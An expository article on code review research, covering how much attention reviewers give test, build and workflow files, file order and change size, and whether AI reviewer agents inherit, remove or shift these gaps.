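# Where code review pays least attention, and whether AI reviewers change that

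## What code review is and how attention to a change is measured

Code review is the inspection of a change to a program by someone other than its author, usually before the change enters the shared code base. In the 1970s it meant a formal meeting with prescribed roles. Today it mostly takes place in a web tool, where one or a few colleagues comment beside the changed lines when they have time. Teams rely on it to catch defects, keep code maintainable and spread knowledge of the system. Reviewers examine some things more closely than others, and now that language models do part of the reviewing, it matters whether they focus on the same places. Comparing them requires a careful definition of attention, because attention leaves only indirect evidence.

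### One pull request from submission to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop changes four files to add a discount for long-standing members. The developer submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into the main code base.

| Place in the list | File | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `.github/workflows/release.yml` | Workflow file | Tells an automated system how to publish a new version, with access to the publishing credentials |
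| 2 | `build.gradle` | Build file | Names the libraries the program needs and how to assemble it |
| 3 | `src/main/Discount.java` | Production code | Calculates the discount in the running shop |
| 4 | `src/test/DiscountTest.java` | Test code | Checks that the discount comes out as intended |

*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, divides code review into six steps: the author creates the change, someone assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the author revises and replies, a reviewer approves the change, and the developer merges it.

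Automated checks usually run on a change before any person reads it. On GitHub, the most widely used platform, many projects use a service called GitHub Actions, which dates from 2019. It runs tests, enforces style rules and scans for suspicious patterns, which reviewers used to do by hand, as *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. So the shop's new test runs against the new discount code before a colleague has read either. A pass means only that the code does what the test expects, so the test would still pass if the developer put the same wrong percentage in both files. The build file gets a rough check too, because the program can't be assembled if that file is broken. The workflow file in this example runs only when the shop publishes a release, so a reviewer's reading may be the only check it gets before the merge.

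In practice, reviewers are less orderly than the six steps suggest. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 real reviews, ranging from 2 to 34,520 changed lines. The reviewers typically began by building context, then moved between reading code, testing it and managing the discussion. With complex changes they improvised, narrowing the scope of the review or dividing the code into chunks by difficulty. They requested changes in 11 of the 25 reviews, left comments in 9 and approved outright in 5. Colleagues had recommended most of the ten as great reviewers, so the average review is probably less thorough. In the shop, the reviewer might read the description, study `Discount.java`, ask for one more case in the test and approve the revised version. The procedure doesn't require the reviewer to look at the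 build file or the workflow file. The approval covers the whole pull request and looks the same whether the reviewer studied four files or one.

The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes, grouped by file. Most tools sort the files alphabetically by path (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022, *First Come First Served*), which tends to put tests at the end. The shop's workflow file comes first only because its path starts with a dot. Reviewers can ignore this order. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, of whom 42.4% reported following the alphabetical list. The rest described other routes, such as starting with the files that matter most.

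### When review is compulsory

Whether a change must be reviewed depends on the platform and its settings. Gerrit, a review tool used by large projects such as Android and OpenStack, puts review before the merge. In the example team in Gerrit's walkthrough, reviewers vote on a scale from −2 to +2, and a change needs at least one +2 and no −2. Two +1 votes do not add up to a +2. But each project configures which votes a change needs, according to Gerrit's guide for GitHub users, and Gerrit's user guide lists direct submission without review as an option.

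GitHub lets each project decide whether to require approval before a merge, and some projects let authors merge their own work. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 939,011 merged pull requests from 182 active GitHub projects, and only 43% had a reviewer. In the rest, a file may have no comments because nobody reviewed it, rather than because a reviewer's attention ran out.

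### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is a language model, usually running as an agent that can open files and issue commands, and it joins the process at the commenting step. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests such agents on its own benchmark, CRBugBench, which has 1,800 review tasks, each containing a bug that humans had confirmed. The agent receives the pull request's title and description, the diff, and a copy of the repository to explore, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. Reading and searching take up 75% of its turns, and running code only 8%. It then writes a list of findings and ranks them by severity. On the discount change, it might open `Discount.java`, search for every place that calls it, and report that the checkout page applies the discount twice.

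In CRBugBench, AI reviewers only report findings. A team could also let an AI reviewer approve pull requests, which is riskier because that approval would also cover all four files. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark on which the best systems caught about a third of known defects, recommends using agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide on merges.

### Three measures of attention, and what they miss

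Review attention is the scrutiny that a file or line gets. The easiest evidence to collect is the record of what reviewers did. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) counted how often developers commented on a file, how long the discussions were and how many reviewers checked the file, across more than 300,000 reviews on Gerrit. Such counts can cover many reviews, but they are hard to interpret. A comment may concern only a variable name, and a reviewer who left no comments may have read the file carefully and found nothing wrong, skimmed it, or never opened it.

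Comments are also scarce and easy to miscount. Only 26,685 of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues gathered, about one in eight, had any review comments. They checked 100 pull requests by hand and found eight in which a single comment asked the author to fix the same problem everywhere it occurred. A reviewer working from the top would tend to leave such a comment on an early file, so later files would look neglected when they were not. Comment counts also don't track bug prevention very well. In Rahman and colleagues' repository data, files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than other files, as one would expect if difficult code attracts both comments and bugs.

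Comment counts alone are close to useless for assessing AI reviewers, since a model can comment on anything. *CR-Bench-v2* scores usefulness and detection separately, and the two scores can differ widely. For example, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial agent, were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

Viewing time is a somewhat better sign of attention. Fregnan and colleagues logged which files were on each participant's screen, although a file can be on screen while the reader is thinking about something else. An agent's action log lists every file it opened. This gives a good approximation of its coverage, the share of the change it inspected, but an agent can open a file without understanding it.

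A more direct approach is to plant bugs and see whether reviewers find them. Fregnan and colleagues gave 106 developers the same five-file Java change with two seeded defects, and randomly assigned which of the two faulty files came first and which came last. Because the groups were otherwise alike, a difference in detection between them is evidence that position caused it, which comment counts alone can't provide. However, the setting was artificial. The researchers wrote the code for the experiment, kept every file between 44 and 63 lines and avoided links between the two faulty files. The participants had no history with the code and would never have to maintain it. Position also made a clear difference for only one of the bugs, a condition that didn't match its documentation. It made no reliable difference for the other, a missing `break` statement that a reader can spot as a pattern.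 An experiment like this therefore measures attention only to the kinds of bug the researchers plant.

Researchers can also use later bug fixes to find escaped defects, which passed review and came to light after the merge, and trace them back to the review that missed them. The reviewers, the code and the consequences are all real, but the tracing is noisy. Rahman and colleagues labelled a file as buggy if the next pull request to touch it contained a bug-fixing commit that modified it, and they recognised such commits by words like "bug", "fix" and "crash". The word list performed well when two evaluators checked it against 384 commits. Linking the fix to the earlier review is less reliable, because the fix may repair a much older defect or respond to a requirement that did not exist at the time of the review. The rule labelled 57% of the file instances as buggy, a share so high that it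 probably includes a good deal of routine maintenance.

Yang and colleagues traced bugs more finely, using a procedure called SZZ. They looked up which commit had last touched the lines that a fix changed, and attributed the bug to the pull request that commit belonged to. SZZ goes wrong when that commit merely tidied a line, because the bug is then attributed to the tidying. They had a language model check the 1,168 best-supported pairs of fix and suspected cause, and it rejected more than a third, leaving 736. In a random sample of 40 bugs from the finished pipeline, which also includes bugs that reviewers caught before the merge, 37 were valid. No filter helps with defects that nobody has noticed yet, which go uncounted.

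### Odds ratios and recall at 5

Most of the human studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 56 developers had the file with the documentation bug first; 34 found the bug and 22 missed it, so the odds were 34/22, or about 1.55. Another 50 developers had the same file last; 18 found it and 32 missed it, which gives 18/32, or about 0.56. The odds ratio for last against first is 0.56/1.55, roughly 0.36. Below 1 means less likely, and 0.36 means 64% lower odds. (Turned upside down, the same result is an odds ratio of 2.75 in favour of the first file.)

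The share of developers who found the bug fell from 61% to 36% when its file came last, so they were about 41% less likely to find it. A survey paper by Rahman and colleagues cites the experiment as showing that they were 64% less likely to find it. This overstates the effect, because 64% is the drop in the odds of finding the bug, not in the probability.

Real pull requests differ in many ways at once, so studies of them usually report adjusted odds ratios. These come from a regression model, and each estimates the effect of one condition while holding the others in the model constant. The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Yang and colleagues' model measures the size of a change in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, so one unit is far more than one extra line. An adjusted ratio is still an association, and anything left out of the model can distort it.

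The usual score for AI reviewers is recall at 5, the share of known bugs that appear among a reviewer's five top-ranked findings. Suppose ten pull requests contain one known bug each, and the AI reviewer lists the bug among its first five findings in six of them, puts it eighth in one and misses it in three. Recall at 5 is then 60%, and recall at 10 is 70%. The score has a cut-off because a developer will not read forty findings to reach the one that matters. Recall at 5 doesn't measure false alarms, and correct reports of other bugs don't count towards it.

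### Inherit, remove or shift

With these tools, we can describe how an AI reviewer might affect a gap in human attention and what would count as evidence.

An AI reviewer *inherits* a gap in human review if it has the same gap. To test this for file order, one could move a bug from the first file to the last and see whether the AI reviewer also becomes less likely to find it. For kinds of file, one could compare its recall on equally serious bugs in production code, tests, build files and workflow files. Existing benchmarks are not always built for this. When Yang and colleagues collected bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge, they discarded comments about tests and comments on anything other than source code. That part of CRBugBench therefore has little bearing on three of the shop's four files.

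An AI reviewer *removes* the gap if the condition that hampers people makes no difference to it. Showing this takes an odds ratio near 1 and enough data to rule out an effect as large as the human one; a small study that finds nothing significant is not enough. The AI reviewer must also find bugs in the places people neglect, at a rate comparable to its rate elsewhere, because a reviewer that misses every bug in every file would show no gap without being an improvement.

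An AI reviewer *shifts* the gap if it closes one and opens another somewhere else. Detecting a shift requires people and AI reviewers to review the same changes, under a condition that affects them differently. In such a comparison by Yang and colleagues, people did relatively better on maintainability problems, with an odds ratio of 2.7 in their favour, and relatively worse on severe bugs, at 0.45. That looks like a shift, but some of the human advantage on maintainability could come from how the bugs were collected. About half come from review comments, so people caught them by definition, and the other half come from reports after the merge, so people missed them by definition. A maintainability problem is more likely to prompt a review comment than a bug report, so it is more likely to be counted as caught by people.

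An AI reviewer can also change where human reviewers direct their attention. If a human reviewer stops reading tests because the AI has already commented on them, this creates a new gap that a benchmark of the AI reviewer alone would not detect. Evidence of such a gap has to come from working teams, by comparing where people commented and which defects escaped before and after the AI reviewer was introduced.

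## What review records show about different kinds of file

The shop's pull request contains both the discount code and its test. In large open-source projects, tests are more likely than the code they test to get no comment. The main evidence comes from Spadini and colleagues, who studied three communities that review on Gerrit: Eclipse, a programming environment; OpenStack, software for running cloud data centres; and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They collected 654,570 reviews and kept the 374,071 that changed source code. To compare file types, they narrowed these to reviews with fewer than 50 files, at least one human reviewer other than the author, and at least one comment.

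### Tests compete with production code for comments

When a change contained both production and test files, 43% of the production files received a comment, against 29% of the test files, an odds ratio of 1.90. Spadini and colleagues describe tests as almost two times less likely to be discussed. This again confuses odds with probability, since a production file was about 1.5 times as likely to get a comment. Production files averaged 3.00 comments each, and test files 1.27. But most files of either kind had no comments, and the researchers rate the overall difference in comment numbers as small.

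The gap disappeared when a change contained only test files or only production files. Reviewers then commented on 48% of test files and 44% of production files. This suggests that reviewers are willing to discuss tests but focus on production code when a change contains both.

The percentages in the second comparison depend partly on how many files each change contains. Spadini and colleagues dropped every review without comments, so a change to a single test file could enter the sample only if someone had commented on that file. Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2023), in *Code Review of Build System Specifications*, avoided this problem by including reviews without comments. They used records from Eclipse and Qt up to March 2022 and found the same pattern in a weaker form. The odds ratio was 1.34 in favour of production code when the two kinds of file were reviewed together, and 0.91 when they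 were reviewed separately, which slightly favours tests. Including reviews without comments lowers the first ratio somewhat, but the absence of OpenStack may matter more, since it supplied 89% of the comments in Spadini and colleagues' data.

Spadini and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, whose answers suggest why tests lose out. Seven said they read the production code first, and three began with the tests. Five admitted that they sometimes don't look at the tests at all, because it is enough to see that they exist. One explained that a bug in production would bring a call from the manager, while a bug in a test would not. Others blamed the tools. A reviewer reading a test in the diff often can't see the code it exercises without searching for it elsewhere. Tests are also mostly new code, which the interviewees found harder to review than an edit, and there can be a lot of it: a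 function that adds two numbers may need some fifteen test cases. (They also tend to come late in the alphabetical list.)

An AI reviewer that can open any file in the repository has less trouble finding the code that a test covers. But records of human reviews can't show whether it gives tests the same low priority as human reviewers do.

### GitHub projects before and after GitHub Actions

Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on six GitHub projects in six programming languages: Pandas (data analysis), Moby (software containers), Spark and Flink (large-scale data processing), VSCode (a code editor) and TensorFlow (machine learning). They began with 213,511 pull requests and removed those without reviewer comments and those that changed only documentation or configuration, which left 68,892.

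In pull requests, reviewers divided their attention more evenly between production and test files than on Gerrit. When a pull request contained both, they commented on 35.9% of production files and 26.7% of test files, an odds ratio of 1.54. When pull requests contained only one kind, the odds ratio was 1.05. Reviewers also left about half as many comments per production file as on Gerrit.

Sun and colleagues suggest that developers have come to value tests more, and that GitHub makes it easier to move between a test and the code it checks. Both explanations may be true, but the projects differ far more than the two platforms do. The odds ratio was about 0.94 in TensorFlow, slightly favouring tests, and about 2.9 in VSCode, favouring production code. With only three communities from one platform and six projects from the other, a different selection could have reversed the comparison.

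The more interesting question for AI reviewers is what happened when these projects adopted GitHub Actions and its automatic checks. Review habits drift over time anyway, so a plain comparison of averages before and after could mistake the drift for an effect. Sun and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break at a known date. Here the date was the day on which a project first added a GitHub Actions configuration. They took twelve 30-day periods on each side of it, left out the 15 days immediately before and after as a time of transition, and lined up the projects so that adoption fell at the same point for all of them. For each period they calculated the odds ratio (OR) of production to test comments, and then fitted this model:

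ln(OR) = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · after adoption + β₃ · time since adoption + β₄ · share of test files + project effect + error

The logarithm is zero when reviewers treat the two kinds of file equally and positive when they favour production code. β₁ measures the trend before adoption, β₂ the jump at adoption, and β₃ any change in the trend afterwards. β₄ adjusts for months in which pull requests contained more tests. The project effect accounts for lasting differences between projects, such as language or team size. If automation drew reviewers towards production code, β₂ or β₃ should be positive.

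Across all six projects, the estimated jump at adoption (β₂) was 0.283 with a p-value of 0.537, so it could easily be chance. When Sun and colleagues removed VSCode, β₂ became 0.329 with a p-value of 0.007. On that estimate, the odds ratio rose by about 39% at adoption, and there was no clear change in the trend afterwards.

The evidence for the shift therefore depends on whether it was fair to leave VSCode out. There is a reasonable case for excluding it. Only 236 of the 24,796 reviewer comments in the project's whole history were on tests, so a monthly odds ratio is based on a handful of comments. The two estimates of β₂ are also close together, as one would expect if VSCode mainly added noise. But Sun and colleagues excluded it after seeing how differently it behaved, and a result that depends on removing one project in six is weak support for the "sharp pivot toward production code" claimed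 in their abstract.

They also tracked the share of changed test files that received a comment in each project. In Pandas and Spark, the monthly median dropped immediately after the project adopted GitHub Actions, and in Spark it kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, it was at or near zero throughout, so it had little room to fall. But Pandas and Spark adopted GitHub Actions about three months apart in 2019, so something else that changed in open-source work around that time could have affected both. Adopting GitHub Actions also doesn't always mark the start of automated testing, since thousands of projects moved from an older service called Travis CI.

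The first review comment fell on a test file in about the same share of pull requests before adoption (25.4%) as after it (26.0%). So if automation did change anything, it changed whether reviewers got to the tests at all, rather than how often they started there.

Some of the missing comments may be unnecessary. When Spadini and colleagues classified 600 comments on tests, 9% pointed out defects, and 43% of those concerned tests that would fail outright, for example because of a wrong file path. Running the tests automatically catches such mistakes, but they account for only about 4% of all comments on tests. A passing test shows only that the code meets the conditions the test checks, so automatic testing is, if anything, a reason to read the tests more carefully. Sun and colleagues found about 28 comments on test defects in a sample from before adoption and about 14 in a sample of the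 same size from after it, although the overall mix of topics did not change significantly.

GitHub Actions is therefore a plausible, though not firm, precedent for AI reviewers. Reviewers can still read the tests when a team uses the service, but a green tick may make reading them feel unnecessary, and a comment from an AI reviewer could have the same effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers who see human attention move after a team adopts an AI tool have to separate the tool's influence from that of the automation already in place.

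Automation and active reviewing can also go together. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) compared projects that ran automated builds often with projects that ran them rarely. Those with frequent builds kept up their review comments better over 48 months. The comparison covers all review comments, not only those on tests, and well-run projects may simply do more automated builds and more reviewing.

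### Build files get fewer comments even on their own

Build files were the main subject for Nejati and colleagues, who analysed 502,931 changes from Eclipse and Qt. They identified the files by name, such as `pom.xml` in Eclipse and `CMakeLists.txt` in Qt, which do roughly the job that `build.gradle` does in the shop. When a change contained both production code and build files, reviewers commented on 14.2% of the production files and 7.2% of the build files. (These shares are lower than Spadini and colleagues' because silent reviews count.)

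The table gives the odds ratios from all three sets of records. A ratio above 1 means the kind of file named first was more likely to get a comment.

| Comparison | Spadini and colleagues, Gerrit | Nejati and colleagues, Gerrit | Sun and colleagues, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and test files, same change | 1.90 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| Production and test files, separate changes | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
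| Production and build files, same change | Not studied | 2.14 | Not studied |
| Production and build files, separate changes | Not studied | 2.09 | Not studied |
| Test and build files, same change | Not studied | 2.02 | Not studied |
| Test and build files, separate changes | Not studied | 2.30 | Not studied |

The gap for build files hardly changes when they are reviewed without production code, so competition from production code can't be the main reason. The nine developers whom Nejati and colleagues interviewed pointed instead to a lack of knowledge and interest. Seven linked the low comment figures to a shortage of expertise, and eight said that significant build changes go to a small group of build maintainers. One of those maintainers said that developers who notice a build change may just add a maintainer as a reviewer and leave the work to them. Another called build tools a "necessary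 evil" that developers ignore until they need them.

A small team like the shop's may have no build maintainer, and a colleague who understands the discount may not know enough about `build.gradle` to comment on it. An AI reviewer might help more here than with tests, because the team may lack experience with build languages that a language model handles well. Testing this conjecture would require measuring the AI reviewer's recall on real build defects.

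### Do tests and build files simply need less review?

Reviewers may say little about these files because the changes need little comment. A build change may only update a version number, for example, and the odds ratios in the table don't adjust for how many lines changed.

Before comparing comments, Spadini and colleagues checked whether tests are less prone to defects. They modeled which files turned out to be defective around a release, using nine properties of each file, and scored how informative each property was on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount of recent change to the file scored highest, at 0.753, and whether the file was a test scored lowest, at 0.085. Knowing that a file is a test helps very little in predicting whether it will have a defect.

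Spadini and colleagues conclude that tests deserve the same care as production code, but the argument has a gap. Their model counts defects that remained after review. If tests get less review and still end up with about as many defects, they may have had fewer to begin with. Tests may still need careful review, because a broken one can go unnoticed for a long time. If a test passes when it should fail, users won't complain about it, and it can also hide a defect in the production code. Earlier research cited in the paper found bugs in the test code of about half the projects examined.

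Changes that contain only tests or only production code are better evidence. Reviewers discussed the two kinds about equally, which would be unlikely if tests needed less discussion. But those tests may not have been typical. A change that touches only tests may fix a test that has already caused trouble, whereas the test in the shop's pull request accompanies a new feature.

The case of build files is less clear. Nejati and colleagues classified 500 comments on them and found that 29.6% pointed out defects. That share was 9.7 percentage points higher than in an earlier sample of comments on production code, and 18.3 points higher than in Spadini and colleagues' sample for tests, when the comparison leaves out categories that never came up for build files. So when reviewers do comment on a build file, they often have a serious reason.

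As a rough estimate, if every file with comments had exactly one, reviewers would have pointed out a defect in about 2 of every 100 build files and 3 of every 100 production files. That gap is narrower than the gap in comments overall, although production files tend to get more comments each, which would widen it. Much of the difference in comments may therefore arise because reviewers discuss style and design less in build files. Or reviewers who don't know the build language may report only the mistakes that are obvious to them. The comments alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

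A short build change can also have effects well outside the diff. For *Understanding the Implications of Changes to Build Systems*, Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2024) built a tool that traces which build commands a change affects. In 77% of the changes they studied, it detected effects on parts of the build system that the author had not edited. In the median change, about 96% of the affected commands were in files that the change didn't touch, so a reviewer who read the whole diff would still not see them. These effects aren't necessarily faults, but they can make even a one-line edit hard to check. In *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?*, Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2026) later set out to test whether this kind of analysis helps reviewers.

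Microsoft's records instead show how often review comments were useful to the author of the change. They cover about 1.5 million comments from five products, including Office and Bing. A classifier labelled each comment as useful or not, relying most heavily on whether the author then changed code within a line of it, and was wrong about one time in six. It rated as useful 70% of comments on source code, 65% of those on build files, 57% of those on Visual Studio solution files (a type of configuration file) and 53% of those on make files (an older kind of build file).

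Comments on build and configuration files may be less useful because reviewers raise false alarms about files with few problems, or because they don't understand the files well enough to find the real ones. Another result from the same records favours the second explanation. Reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 32% to 37% for those seeing it for the first time. Familiarity made a much bigger difference than the type of file, and most developers are less familiar with build and configuration files than with the code they work on every day.

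### Files that the records leave out

Apart from those Microsoft figures, these studies have no data on how reviewers treat configuration files. Spadini and colleagues considered only source code, excluding configuration files, JSON data files and README documents. Nejati and colleagues considered only production code, tests and build files. Sun and colleagues used configuration files to determine when projects adopted GitHub Actions, but they compared only production and test files. The studies therefore provide no odds ratio for a workflow file like the shop's `release.yml`, even though it has access to the publishing credentials.

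The records only partly cover dependencies, the outside libraries that a program relies on. Build files often name them, and 3.2% of the build comments that Nejati and colleagues classified were about libraries and plugins, with another 3.2% about the versions of external components. Their categories do not include lock files, which a tool normally generates to list the exact version of every library. The main studies also leave out other generated files and documentation, so their figures can't show whether reviewers skip these files or whether skipping them does harm.

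Researchers have studied some of these files elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' survey of 327 code review studies lists work on documentation and on infrastructure code, which describes servers and networks so that a tool can set them up. Little was known about how infrastructure code is reviewed, so Bessghaier, Ouni and colleagues (2025) examined its review in OpenStack projects in *Towards understanding code review practices for infrastructure-as-code*.

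## What review records show about large changes and file order

Developers often repeat the rule that large changes should be reviewed no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The evidence for this range is weaker than such precise numbers suggest. Later review records do support the general idea that a file gets fewer comments when it is one of many in a change, and even fewer when it appears late in the file list. It is much less clear that these files end up with more bugs.

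### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

The rule comes from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, ran it with the team behind MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing product. The company's own summary appears in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Fifty developers on three continents used SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator, to review every change before it entered the shared code base. The tool recorded how many lines each review covered and how long it took. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. If the 3.2 million are lines under review, the average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum.

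SmartBear measured the quality of a review by its defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. It counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The tool's defect data were not reliable enough, so SmartBear picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects from the discussions, according to Conley in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, although 61% of the reviews found none. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average density, and density dropped sharply above 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

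This result is hard to interpret because defect density is the number of defects found divided by the size of the change. Conley also reports that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady pace, with 94% of reviews finding fewer than 20 an hour, whatever their size. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and spends one hour on every change. The density is then 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change, even though the reviewer worked equally well on both. In this example, density halves whenever the change doubles in length, with no threshold at 200 or 400 lines.

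SmartBear counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the drop doesn't show how many they missed. If the longer change contained five times as many defects as the shorter one, the reviewer missed most of them. But a long change may consist largely of moved or repetitive code with few defects.

Another result from the study has the same problem. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made the reviewers less critical. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other lines. Conley found the second more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study doesn't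 report.

Because SmartBear has a commercial interest, its claims about the tool call for more caution than the size limit does. The company's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the lightweight process saved four hours per review compared with formal inspections, but the study had no control group doing formal inspections on the same code.

Claims about the size limit have also grown stronger as they have been repeated. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, which ends by offering a free trial of the tool, says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. A count of the defects reviewers found isn't enough to calculate that percentage, because it also depends on how many they missed. Atlassian's *code review best practices*, from another vendor of development tools, attributes the limit to Cisco without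 mentioning SmartBear in that passage.

The Cisco data don't establish where the size limit for a change should be, though keeping changes small may well be good advice. The case for applying the same limit to an AI reviewer is even weaker, since the usual justification is how long a person can concentrate.

### Comments thin out down the list

Fregnan and colleagues examined file order in 138 Java projects on GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars. They collected 219,476 pull requests and concentrated on those with two to ten files. They removed comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each thread, because a thread can grow long for reasons unrelated to the file's position. The files listed first had the most comments, and the number declined down the list. The correlation between a file's relative position and its number of comments was −0.203, on a scale where 0 means no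 relation and −1 means a perfect decline.

Late files may differ from early ones in other ways, of course. Tests tend to come late in the alphabet, and they get fewer comments anyway. So Fregnan and colleagues fitted a hurdle model, which handles the many files without comments by splitting the question in two. One part estimates whether a file gets any comment at all, and the other estimates how many it gets if it does. The first part has this form:

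ln(odds of any comment) = β₀ + β₁ · position + β₂ · lines added + β₃ · lines deleted + β₄ · test file + β₅ · number of commenters

Position is the file's place in the order divided by the number of files, so it runs from 0.2 to 1 in a pull request with five files. The model covers only pull requests with at least three files, all of them Java, and leaves out files with 1,000 or more added lines.

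The estimate for β₁ was −0.343, so in a five-file pull request, the last file's odds of getting a comment are about 0.76 times those of an otherwise similar first file. The estimate for β₄ was −0.707, so being a test multiplies the odds by about 0.49. Position therefore matters less than whether the file is a test. Among files that got comments, later files and tests also got fewer.

These figures cover the whole life of a pull request, including changes made during review. A reviewer's request can lead the author to edit more files, which then receive comments too. Fregnan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the code as first submitted. The correlation weakened to −0.152, and the odds for the last of five files rose to about 0.84 times those of the first. The estimate for tests hardly changed. Some of the apparent effect of position thus seems to come from changes made during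 review, but most of it remains.

Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a blog post that reanalyses the same data, finds a steeper decline, with each successive file getting about 16% fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file would get half as many comments as the first. One likely reason for the difference is that the post uses each file's position in the list without dividing it by the list's length. A ninth file exists only in a pull request with at least nine files, where every file tends to get fewer comments, and the post doesn't list the total number of files among its factors. Its model explains 36% of the variation in comments, and the post's author calls it a rough guide.

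The same pattern appears in commercial software. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) draws on 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming environment made by JetBrains, the researchers' employer. Excluding reviews with only one changed file and those without comments on the changed files left 9,475. On average, these reviews had about 15 files, of which fewer than two received comments. The correlation between a file's position and comments was −0.121, which is weaker than on GitHub and isn't adjusted for tests or the number of changed lines.

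The hurdle model covers only Java files, so it isn't evidence that reviewers of the shop's pull request would examine `release.yml`, a workflow file, more closely because it comes first. A reviewer who doesn't understand the file may scroll past it. `DiscountTest.java` comes last, and position alone would reduce the attention it gets.

### Sorting by size of change

If reviewers run out of attention before the end of the list, the files that most need it should come first. Bagirov and colleagues tested putting the file with the most changed lines at the top. They treated every file with a comment as needing attention and checked how high each order would have placed those files.

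One measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all reviews of 1 divided by the position of the first file with a comment. A review scores 1/2 if that file is second and 1/4 if it is fourth. Alphabetical order scored 0.538 and largest change first scored 0.560, a statistically significant but very small improvement. The improvement was larger for Kotlin files, from 0.448 to 0.538. There was no clear difference for Java files, or for files that reviewers passed over at first and commented on only in a later round. These last are the most interesting cases, but they came from only 235 reviews.

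The comparison between alphabetical order and sorting by size is biased in both directions. Success is measured by the comments of reviewers who saw the files in alphabetical order, which favors that order. Bagirov and colleagues found signs of this when they shuffled the files at random and the score fell to 0.491. Alphabetical order also isn't quite arbitrary, as they treat it, because a path beginning `src/main` always comes before one beginning `src/test`. On the other hand, a file with 300 changed lines offers more to comment on than a file with three, so sorting by size will place many comments near the top even if the small change has the serious bug.

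Past review records can't show whether a new file order would help, because nobody reviewed those changes in that order. A better test is to give reviewers a reordered list. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with 29 expert reviewers, in which the files that a model predicted would need attention came first. Reviewers left 23% more comments than with the usual order and identified slightly more of the files that needed work.

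### The order reviewers actually follow

Reviewers can also choose their own order. Bouraffa and colleagues reconstructed that order from comment times in 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. For each pull request, they used only one reviewer's comments from the first round of review, since an earlier comment can send the next reviewer to a particular file. They counted a review as out of order if the reviewer went back up the file list at least once to leave a comment.

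By this measure, 44.6% of the reviews were out of order. The share was above half when reviewers commented on three or more files, but some increase is inevitable because more files give more chances to move back up the list. Three files can be arranged in six ways, and only one is alphabetical, so reviewers who ignored the list would be out of order five times in six. The list therefore still has some influence. In reviews with comments on four or more files, even the out-of-order ones tended to follow alphabetical order overall. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the default order when a review gets large, which is also when they are most likely to lose attention before the end.

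The researchers then checked whether the out-of-order reviews followed some other order. Of these reviews, 20.6% went from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% began with the files most similar to the pull request's title and description. Where both tests and production code were present, 29% covered all the tests first. These shares probably overstate how often reviewers chose these orders deliberately. If a reviewer commented on two files in reverse alphabetical order, the larger change will often have come first by chance, and most of the largest-first reviews had comments on only a few files. The researchers did not calculate how often reviews would match these orders by chance.

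Out-of-order reviewers also commented on a larger share of the files, 42.1% compared with 39.0%. Bouraffa and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging reviewers to depart from alphabetical order. But the causation could easily run the other way, since a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to go back up the list. Comment times also show only where reviewers commented. A reviewer may read every file from top to bottom and then return to the important one to comment.

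In the survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered the default alphabetical order the best one, and 63.9% were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs. These are opinions, so they don't show that the order causes reviewers to miss bugs.

### What each additional file does to the odds of a comment

The largest set of records on change size comes from Rahman and colleagues, who studied 133 Apache Software Foundation projects and 49 other popular GitHub projects. Their main analysis covers 330,343 pull requests with at least two files. According to their breakdown of sizes, all of these had a reviewer, so the many merges without one can't explain the result.

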